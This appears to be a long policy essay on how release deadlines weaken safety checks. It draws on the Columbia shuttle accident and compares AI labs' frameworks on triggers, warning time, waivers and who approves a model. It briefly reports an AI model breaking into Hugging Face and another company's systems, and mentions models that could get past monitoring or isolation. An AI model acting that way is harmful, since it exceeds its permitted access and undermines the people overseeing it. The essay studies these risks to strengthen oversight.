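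### Columbia and the date of February 19, 2004

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It also found "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement" to deliver part of the International Space Station by a certain date.

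NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The station had gone far over budget. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation", and the agency had to show that it could keep to a schedule and a budget. If it failed, construction might stop with a much smaller station than NASA wanted. NASA's new management saw an on-time launch of Node 2 as proof that its methods worked, and dismissed suggestions that the date would be hard to meet.

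Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, mentioned the milestone constantly, and a screen saver counted down to it. At the board's press conference (transcript published by SpaceRef), board member Steven Wallace was asked how the recommendations would relieve the pressure from the station program. He said that things like the screen saver can build morale, but that past some point they become "another subtle form of pressure". *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. Executives who want to know whether a date is squeezing safety work shouldn't rely on what their managers tell them.

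#### How an anomaly became an action item

The shuttle program had something close to a safety gate. When managers classed a problem as an In-Flight Anomaly, a named part of NASA had to resolve it, or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. On October 7, 2002, a piece of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off Atlantis's tank and hit one of the booster rockets. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later struck Columbia. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done with every earlier known loss from that spot.

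The managers refused and instead gave the fuel tank team an "action", which meant finding the cause and proposing a fix. The team's report was due on December 5, after the next shuttle's planned launch on November 10. The due date then slipped until after Columbia's planned return. The managers had replaced a condition on the next launch with a task that had its own due date, so the shuttles could keep flying when that date slipped. The open action wasn't raised at Columbia's readiness review, and the program's rules didn't require it to be.

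At the review for the flight before Columbia's, the fuel tank project argued that the tank was safe because foam had never caused serious damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the area where it had come off before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation behind this estimate a "sleight-of-hand effort" because it left out three known losses and included the other side of the tank, which had never been seen to shed foam. The board found seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. At that rate, there was a 19 percent chance that foam would come off that area on at least one of the two flights before the fuel tank team reported back. Most such losses had done little damage, but NASA had not worked out how much damage a bad one could do.

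It is harder to say how much of this the date explains. NASA had been getting used to foam for two decades. In 1992, long before the February 2004 target existed, it called foam damage an accepted risk and for the first time launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still open. The board said only that the need to keep to the Node 2 schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision not to call the Atlantis loss an anomaly. Managers also had another reason to launch, because a delay beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit. The date probably mattered most by making it harder to question a convenient belief people already held, that foam damage was an acceptable risk.

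Analysts spotted the foam strike on the second day of Columbia's flight. When debris hit Atlantis in 1988, Mission Control had immediately asked the crew to inspect the shuttle with a camera on its robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on this flight, and its managers declined to have the crew look for damage or to request pictures from other sources. The board found that the managers' belief that foam couldn't hurt the shuttle and the need to stay on schedule outweighed the engineers' concerns.

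NASA had reversed the burden of proof in a similar way before the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which a failed seal in a booster rocket destroyed the shuttle 73 seconds after launch. According to the commission that investigated, the agency had asked a contractor to prove that launching would be dangerous, when it should have asked for proof that launching was safe. Columbia's engineers faced an even harder demand, because they needed the pictures to prove that the wing was damaged. At an AI lab, losing 30 days of testing makes a safety gate harder to pass if the lab has to show that its model is safe, but easier if testers have to show that the model is dangerous.

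#### An authority with no stake in the schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called deadlines an important management tool. It recommended that NASA review them regularly to make sure the agency understood and accepted any extra risk taken to meet them. It also recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main organizational remedy was an independent technical authority. The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The managers who reclassified the Atlantis foam loss were also responsible for the launch schedule, and the board's plan would have taken such decisions away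 from them.

This kind of remedy doesn't remove deadline pressure. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described how, three years after the accident, NASA was hurrying to meet a new deadline of 2010 for finishing the station. The agency had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before it finished testing whether the tank was safe.

Some reviewers of NASA's return to flight saw a related problem in how the agency carried out the board's recommendations. In comments that SpaceRef published, they observed that once NASA had publicly committed to an achievement, it did not want to back down, so it lowered the standard to a "best effort" to appear to have succeeded. They warned that when mandatory requirements become goals under pressure, people learn that "nothing is mandatory".

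An independent authority can also have formal power and still struggle to be heard. Roberto (2026) quoted from NASA's investigation of the troubled crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Technical authorities and other groups within NASA felt that the program's leaders undervalued or ignored their input and had made up their minds before hearing everyone. Some people stopped speaking up. But others at NASA intervened, and the agency analyzed more data before deciding how to bring the crew home. The outcome was better than Columbia's, although the technical authorities apparently needed help to achieve it.

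### Applying the findings to AI labs

Carpenter's team compared risky drug approvals with ordinary ones, whereas investigators studied Columbia because it was lost. The shuttle completed 87 missions between its return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia, many of them under similar pressure, and nobody wrote a report on how the schedule affected those missions. The accident reports show in detail how a date can weaken a safety check, but a lab can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

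NASA has also met a difficult dated target, so the Columbia accident doesn't show that organizations should never set one. In 1961, when NASA had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight, President Kennedy gave it until the end of the decade to reach the Moon, and it landed there in July 1969. But Apollo had immense resources, whereas NASA had to meet the Node 2 date on a budget that Congress and the White House were trying to hold down. Even with Apollo's resources, three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967.

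Labs that set their own dates can move them, whereas the FDA could not move its deadlines without asking Congress. But the December surge suggests that people may rush even when nobody would punish them for waiting. A lab's date also creates more pressure than the end of the calendar year, because its executives have announced it and its staff, investors and competitors are watching. The Node 2 date is probably the closer comparison. NASA could in principle have postponed it at any time, but its managers had made meeting it a test of their own competence.

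FDA reviewers work for the public, but the people who judge whether an AI model is safe usually work for the company that wants to release it, and no US agency has to approve the model first. If a deadline can affect an outside regulator's judgment, it seems likely to affect an in-house reviewer's at least as much. This is an inference, since nobody has run Carpenter's comparison on AI models.

A drug may stay on sale for decades, and doctors, patients and manufacturers can report harm for as long as anyone takes it. A lab may replace a model within months, before a rare fault has produced enough reports for anyone to notice a pattern. But a lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers much faster than the FDA can get a drug out of people's homes, and NASA had no way to call back a launch. Some rushed releases therefore do less harm than you would expect from the drug figures.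 Switching off the model doesn't help if somebody has stolen its weights, or if it has already broken into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Labs could start collecting better evidence now by recording, for each model, how many days before the due date it passed each gate, which waivers it received, and which problems emerged afterwards. One lab's releases would be too few for a useful comparison, since even with 314 drugs Carpenter got an interval from 1.5 to 7.9. Several labs could pool their records, or a single lab could compare its individual safety decisions, which are much more numerous than its releases. Labs should also record the reviews that finished early and the dates they postponed, because accident records alone would have the same gap as the shuttle record.

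## When a safety check falls due: capability, stage, release or calendar

When a model runs late, its safety check may get less time, depending partly on what makes the check due. Frontier safety frameworks and AI laws use four kinds of trigger. Under a capability trigger, a lab must carry out a check or add a safeguard once a model can do something dangerous. Under a stage trigger, it must do so before moving the model to a new stage, such as a larger training run or use by its own staff. A release trigger applies when outsiders get access to the model, and a calendar trigger applies after a set amount of time.

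Most frameworks combine several triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of three labs' early policies, found that they typically scheduled tests during training, before deployment and after it.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on capability triggers. A model that reaches High capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before using it internally on a large scale, because a model that is good at hacking might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

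A safeguard is already needed when a model reaches the threshold, so a lab that only starts building it then is late. One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical self-improvement applies even later. OpenAI calls it a "lagging indicator" because a model meets it only after speeding up progress fivefold for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before this condition required it to halt.

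The lab also has to recognize when a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already committed to a simpler rule of writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

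A lab also has a reason not to check too thoroughly whether it has crossed a capability threshold. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy was that crossing a threshold could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had done so.

OpenAI's monitoring rule from August 2026 also uses an existing model as its threshold, requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons are crude, but testers can make them quickly and don't have to agree on what counts as dangerous. They still depend on judging the new model correctly. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, by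 Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A lab that decides which models to monitor by estimating their abilities will tend not to monitor the ones it underestimates.

A lab can partly correct for this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it can't rule that out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company doing this even without direct evidence, and OpenAI did it with Astra in August. But OpenAI reached that conclusion after only a few days of test results, so the precaution gave it very little time to prepare.

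### Stages of development

OpenAI has since added stage triggers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on September 28, 2026, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI eventually wants this documentation to become a safety case, a full argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants.

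OpenAI's guidelines require the company to complete documentation covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring before it starts or continues a training run, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague then writes a critique, and the training team has to answer it. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole.

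In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards in three stages. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

These documents supplement the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI does not appear to have replaced. OpenAI announced a revision in August, but its *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds on September 1, and the company had apparently not published version 3 by early December. The April 2025 rule on halting development of a fully automated AI researcher therefore still applies.

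A lab can plan for a stage trigger more easily than for a capability trigger, because it knows roughly when its next run will start and doesn't have to judge how dangerous the model is first. The trigger's weakness is that the lab decides what counts as a stage. Before the July incidents, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitoring did not cover every run or every use of a model with tools. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so testing a dangerous model evidently needs its own gate.

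Internal deployment also tends to grow gradually. A lab may give a model to ten researchers, then to a hundred, then connect it to the systems that train other models. If the rule covers only "large-scale" use, someone has to decide which step made the use large-scale, and that is easiest to decide afterward.

### Releases, and what the laws require

Lawmakers mostly use release triggers, perhaps because a release is easy for an outsider to see. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Similarly, the EU code of practice has developers complete a model report by the time they put a model on the market.

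A safety check triggered by release does not cover internal deployment, where OpenAI's automated researcher would work. The company's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight.

California partly fills this gap with a calendar trigger. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The rule's effect depends largely on what the state accepts as reasonable. Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The summary may also cover a risk the lab is already taking, and the lab doesn't have to wait for a response.

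The EU code also requires checks at regular intervals. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if later training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. These requirements are useful because a lab can improve a model a great deal after its first release.

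New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both deadlines start after an incident, so they can improve the response but can't stop a lab from passing a gate too early.

### Reports on a calendar

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model since the last one. A late training run can't shorten this interval, and the company can't avoid the report by failing to declare that a threshold has been reached.

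But a lab may start using a new model and replace it before it appears in a report. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that staff start using the day after that date may not appear for about seven months.

Two of Anthropic's rules narrow the gap. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also analyze a riskier internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses greater risks. A slow decision therefore postpones the deadline, and staff may have begun using the model well before then.

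Even in 30 days, at the rate OpenAI reported for mid-August, agents would do about 65 working days of research for each human researcher. Anthropic's rule requires it only to publish the analysis, so staff can keep using the model while others write the analysis.

A calendar date can also cause the kind of rushing seen at the FDA. Under its first policy, Anthropic had to test its models every three months. It finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's full abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. This may well have produced better tests, but it also doubled the time in which the models could change between tests.

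### How the spacing of tests sets the safety margin

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also required a new round of tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The company also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

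The buffer has to be larger than the spacing between tests because a model can narrowly miss the warning level on one test. Suppose testers examine a model with just under a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous, and they see no warning. They test again after a fourfold increase, when the model has just under two thirds of the dangerous amount. They see the warning this time, but the lab can increase effective compute by only about another 50 percent before the model is dangerous.

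In general, if the buffer is b and the lab tests after every k-fold rise, the lab can count on a warning while effective compute still has to grow by a factor of b/k. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the warning comes at least ln(b/k)/ln(g) years ahead. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold growth a year as an example of normal progress, with a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in methods. Progress at double that rate would be 81-fold. With a sixfold buffer, the guaranteed warning times are:

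| Tests after every | Latest warning, as a share of the dangerous amount | Warning time at 9-fold yearly growth | Warning time at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold rise | 33% | 183 days | 91 days |
| 4-fold rise | 67% | 67 days | 34 days |
| 6-fold rise | 100% | none | none |

A lab has even less time within a single training run. Suppose a run takes 120 days, adds effective compute evenly from zero, and produces a dangerous model on the last day. Testers could narrowly miss the warning on day 20 and not see it until day 80. The lab would then have 40 days to build its safeguards, unless it stopped the run.

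OpenAI's first framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was stricter than Anthropic's policy and required tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended the closer spacing by pointing to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions. This ability fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. An ability that emerged over a threefold increase could appear entirely between two of Anthropic's tests, but at least one of OpenAI's would take place while it was emerging.

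The buffer was also the weaker part of Anthropic's rule. The company later admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish a sixfold buffer. Its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The 67 days in the table are therefore what the rule would have provided if the tests had worked as planned.

Compute has also become a less reliable guide to when a model needs testing. OpenAI noted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The 2025 framework instead has OpenAI run automated tests on every covered model before deployment, as well as any tests at checkpoints.

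If labs schedule safety checks by calendar, the amount of progress between checks depends on how fast AI is advancing. When effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, which is a smaller increase than Anthropic's original rule allowed between checks. If the rate of progress doubled, to 81-fold growth a year, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, exceeding a sixfold buffer. Anthropic treats such a doubling as a sign that AI has crossed the company's threshold for automated research, if automation plausibly caused much of it. A fixed calendar would therefore give the least warning just as AI began to automate research successfully.

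### Warning time, lead time and forecasts

A lab can finish a safeguard before it is needed only if its warning time is at least as long as the safeguard's lead time. Suppose a safeguard takes 180 days to build and the warning comes 67 days before the threshold. The lab must then either hold the model for 113 days or go on without the safeguard. The gate can still work, but only if the lab is willing to accept that delay.

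The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold, set below the dangerous capability level, that is meant to show when a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one hacking capability without reaching the dangerous level. Google DeepMind then sped up its work on safeguards because it thought a version released in the next few months might reach that level.

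A lab could get more warning by setting its alert thresholds lower. If effective compute grew ninefold a year and the lab tested at every fourfold rise, guaranteeing 180 days' warning would require a buffer of about twelvefold, double Anthropic's. Testers would have to recognize the danger in a model with a twelfth of the effective compute of the dangerous one, when it could still do little that was dangerous. Setting an alert that early would therefore require them to forecast how the ability grows.

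For safeguards that take a long time to put in place, a lab therefore needs an explicit forecast of when it will reach the threshold. The EU code requires one from developers who sign it. They must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They must also describe which safeguards each tier would need, so the same document covers both the safeguards and the estimated timing.

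Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, and a lab sees a 10 percent chance of reaching the threshold within nine months and a 50 percent chance within 18. If the lab starts today, it has a 90 percent chance of being ready in time. If it plans around the 18-month estimate and starts in nine months, its chance is 50 percent. If it waits for a warning two months before the threshold, it will be seven months late, however accurate the warning is. The lab should schedule slow safeguards from the early end of its forecast rather than the middle.

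OpenAI's framework has a weaker version of this rule. It calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model that has reached Critical or that the company forecasts will reach it. The requirement applies to particular models and sets no deadline for forecasts. OpenAI could plan for an automated researcher by March 2028 and still say, correctly, that no model in development is on course for Critical. But if the safeguards take a year, OpenAI would need to start on them by March 2027, when it may not have begun training the model that needs them.

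The lab also has to know what to build before it can start. GovAI noted that Anthropic's old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond its models' current capabilities, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic considered the old approach too rigid, and it may be right that detailed plans for distant models would soon go out of date. But planning only one level ahead leaves less time for slow work, such as isolating a network.

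OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a shared threshold (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Perplexity usually improves fairly smoothly as labs add computing power, so a lab could estimate months ahead when it would reach a given score. Dangerous abilities may not increase in step with improvements in perplexity, though, and the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a lab would have to do to pass it.

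Forecasts can be biased too, because a lab that benefits from leaving a threshold undeclared also benefits from predicting that it is far off. Others can at least compare a written forecast with the lab's own target. If a lab tells investors to expect an automated researcher in 2028 and tells regulators that it expects to cross the relevant threshold in 2031, it should have to explain the difference.

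### Using a model before its audit is finished

Anthropic's rule on alignment audits is hard to place under any of the four triggers. The audit examines how a model tends to behave, partly by studying its internal activity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a goal of auditing any significantly more capable model before public release. For new internal deployments, however, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the audit is finished. Staff must then complete the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time".

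Only release has to wait for the audit, because the officer usually allows internal use to begin first. The audit looks like it has a stage trigger because the officer has to approve internal use, but for that use it has a calendar trigger with no date set.

Labs have good reasons to allow some use of a model before its audit is complete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of the long-task model, before the company paused it, had revealed kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. A lab that barred staff from using any model until its audit was complete would learn about such failures later. Audits can also be slow. Anthropic warned that applying its interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before initial release. The safety researchers who do this work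 also need access to the model.

OpenAI's experience supports early use that is limited and easy to stop. Anthropic's exception sets no limit on the number of users or on what the model may work on, and it has no end date. An unaudited model could help write the training code or choose the training data for its successor, and switching it off later wouldn't undo that.

The missing end date matters most when a lab is behind schedule. If permission expired after 30 days, staff would lose access to the model if the audit ran late, so those who wanted to use it would have a reason to help the auditors finish. When the limit is only a "reasonable period", staff can keep using the unaudited model while the audit runs late, so they have little reason to move people onto the audit.

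As of July 2026, Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss in its Risk Reports how it decided to deploy riskier internal models between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. In October, the company retired the goal that contained the exception while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. It didn't announce a fixed time limit to replace the "reasonable period".

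Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed a stricter rule for the most consequential internal use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested that the law should make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would be a stage trigger with a minimum testing window that a late training run couldn't shorten. While auditors examined the new model, staff could still use it under monitoring for other work and find failures that appear only in use.

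## Who decides that a gate is passed, and disputes over release dates

A wait of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei proposed, would give auditors time to examine a new model, but somebody would still have to decide whether their findings were good enough. If that person had also promised the model by a certain date, the extra time might not change the decision.

For a gate to stop work, a lab needs exit criteria that it wrote before anyone saw the results, a decider who doesn't own the date, and a rule for waivers. (Someone owns a date if they set it or have to answer for missing it.)

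### Exit criteria

Robert Cooper, who developed the stage-gate method that many manufacturers use for new products, gave each gate a list of things the team must deliver, criteria for judging them, and a decision to continue, stop, hold or redo the work. He later complained that managers at many companies almost never stopped a project at a gate.

An exit criterion can be very short. When GPT‑4o launched, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was "high" or below. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) repeats this rule from the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which OpenAI had published five months before the launch.

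The timing of the written criterion matters because people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose a lab has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it answers more than 40 of 100 virology questions correctly, and the model gets 43 right a week before launch. Somebody will reread the questions and may find, in good faith, that five of those 43 were badly worded. Without them the score is 38 out of 95, or exactly 40 percent, and the model passes. If the model had got 37 right, nobody would have reread the questions. With a written criterion, the lab can still throw out bad questions, but it has to do so openly and should rerun the test.

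In its current framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A model that crosses one may have reached a dangerous level of capability, but OpenAI also uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to make the final finding. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. OpenAI must then be confident that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI doesn't specify how much assurance this takes, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

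Anthropic has a good argument against fixing tests too early. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It reasoned that old tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

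Anthropic is probably right about the tests, but a lab can update its tests and still keep a fixed standard for how strong the evidence must be. It could also allow reviewers to hold back a model that passed every test but not to release one that failed. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI includes the first half of this arrangement, allowing a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

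OpenAI still has no published exit criterion for the most dangerous models. On September 1, 2026, it rated Astra as its first model with Critical hacking ability, although its framework had left the safeguards for that level to a later version. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, complained that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need". The safeguards may well be good, but OpenAI was choosing them when it already wanted to release the model.

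### Holding the review when the evidence is ready

A lab can hold a safety review because the evidence is ready or because the scheduled date has arrived. US defense guidance favors event-driven reviews, in which a program manager waits to hold the review until the system meets the conditions for starting it. GAO, which audits weapons programs, has long advised them to finish 90 percent of their engineering drawings by the critical design review, after which they start building. If a program has finished only 60 percent of the drawings by the planned date and holds the review anyway, the reviewers can do little more than ask the engineers how confident they are about the rest.

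In the earlier example, a model was due on day 180 and training was meant to end on day 120. If the lab sets its safety review for day 170 and training ends late, on day 150, the reviewers see the results of 20 days of testing instead of 50. On the exponential curve, testers will have found 49 percent of the findable problems instead of 81 percent. If the lab instead holds the review after 50 days of testing, on day 200, the model comes out late but the reviewers have the evidence they were supposed to have.

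A team that doesn't want an event-driven review can keep delaying it by saying that it isn't ready. This does little harm if the model can't advance to the next stage until the review takes place. But if staff are already using the model, as Anthropic usually allows before an alignment audit is finished, they lose nothing by delaying the review. A lab that waits for the evidence therefore has to limit what staff may do with the model in the meantime.

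### Waivers

A lab may have a good reason to let a model pass a gate without meeting every condition, for example if defenders urgently need it to find security holes that attackers are already using. The waiver should specify what the model may do and when the waiver expires. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the release date should sign it, as the Columbia accident investigators recommended for the shuttle.

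OpenAI and Anthropic both have something like a waiver for competition. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but they include no end date, and the framework leaves the decision with the company's leadership.

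At Anthropic, who must approve a Risk Report depends on how the company justifies going ahead. If it argues largely that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The company must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the justification doesn't rely on competitors, only the chief executive and one other officer need to approve the report, which gives those two some reason to describe the risk as low in absolute terms.

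Neither company lists a missed release date as grounds for a waiver, which is sensible. But a team that can't get a waiver can often get the same result by deciding that the criterion has been met, especially when the criterion is a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's governance framework guards against this a little by requiring the company, when it accepts a model's remaining risk, to write down its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would stop holding. That record could usefully include how long testers had planned to work and how long they got.

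### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. It can find the safeguards adequate, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. Under the framework, it tries to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms, so members who recommend a delay are advising the people who decide whether to reappoint them.

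Altman announced the March 2028 target with Pachocki and would also decide whether the automated researcher passes its gate, so at this level the same person is responsible for the date and the safety decision. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a chief executive has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and that advisers who could block any launch might block too many. That is a good reason to let someone overrule the advisers, but that person needn't be the one who announced the date.

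The group also depends on the people who bring it evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the story without asking the company, then added its denial. OpenAI said that the team still existed and that its leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now hold these responsibilities. Either way, somebody has to notice when small losses of testing time in each team add up to a large loss for the gate as a whole.

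#### The committee that can say no

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above management and belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General recorded that the committee would have an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. In safety decisions, committee members and the company's directors may consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

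On paper, the committee is close to an independent authority, and it has held models back. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

Not For Private Gain, which quoted the testimony, doubted that the committee could do this reliably. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter was also a director of the company. The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them with oversight. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It had recently added two directors, who sit on both boards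 and run companies that are notable OpenAI customers.

A committee like this mostly sees a model when management brings it one. By then the launch may be days away, with customers expecting it. Members who had helped approve the company's business plans would also know what a delay would cost, even though they aren't allowed to consider stockholders' interests. The two formal delays suggest that the committee can still hold back a release in those circumstances, but Kolter didn't disclose enough detail to tell whether these were hard cases.

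It is also unclear how much power the committee has over a model that OpenAI never releases. The agreement mentions halting releases and, more broadly, overseeing "model development and deployment". OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines which decisions need the committee's approval. This matters for the March 2028 target because OpenAI could reach it without releasing a model.

### Who decides at Anthropic

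At Anthropic, staff draft each Risk Report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the trust, which learn of the decision only after it is made, except when the argument about competitors plays a major role.

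The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two officers. If in practice each can block the other, a gate needs two people's approval, which is better than one. But the Responsible Scaling Officer has conflicting jobs. He approves models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations, although at least one board member must also receive any complaint about his own conduct.

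Anthropic gave the post in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also its chief science officer. He understands the models very well, but he is also close to the research schedule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is responsible for the company's results as well as its safety. Anthropic doesn't have a dated capability target like OpenAI's, so neither man has promised the public an automated researcher by a certain month, though both presumably still care when the next Claude model comes out.

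External reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out significant information. Since April 2026 the trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust see the report, and may later require this.

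Neither company routinely lets an outside body hold back a model. OpenAI's committee is formally the stronger check because it can stop a release on its own initiative. Anthropic automatically involves its trust when the company makes one especially tempting argument, that competitors are worse, whereas OpenAI's committee has to choose to step in.

### GPT-4o's single week of testing

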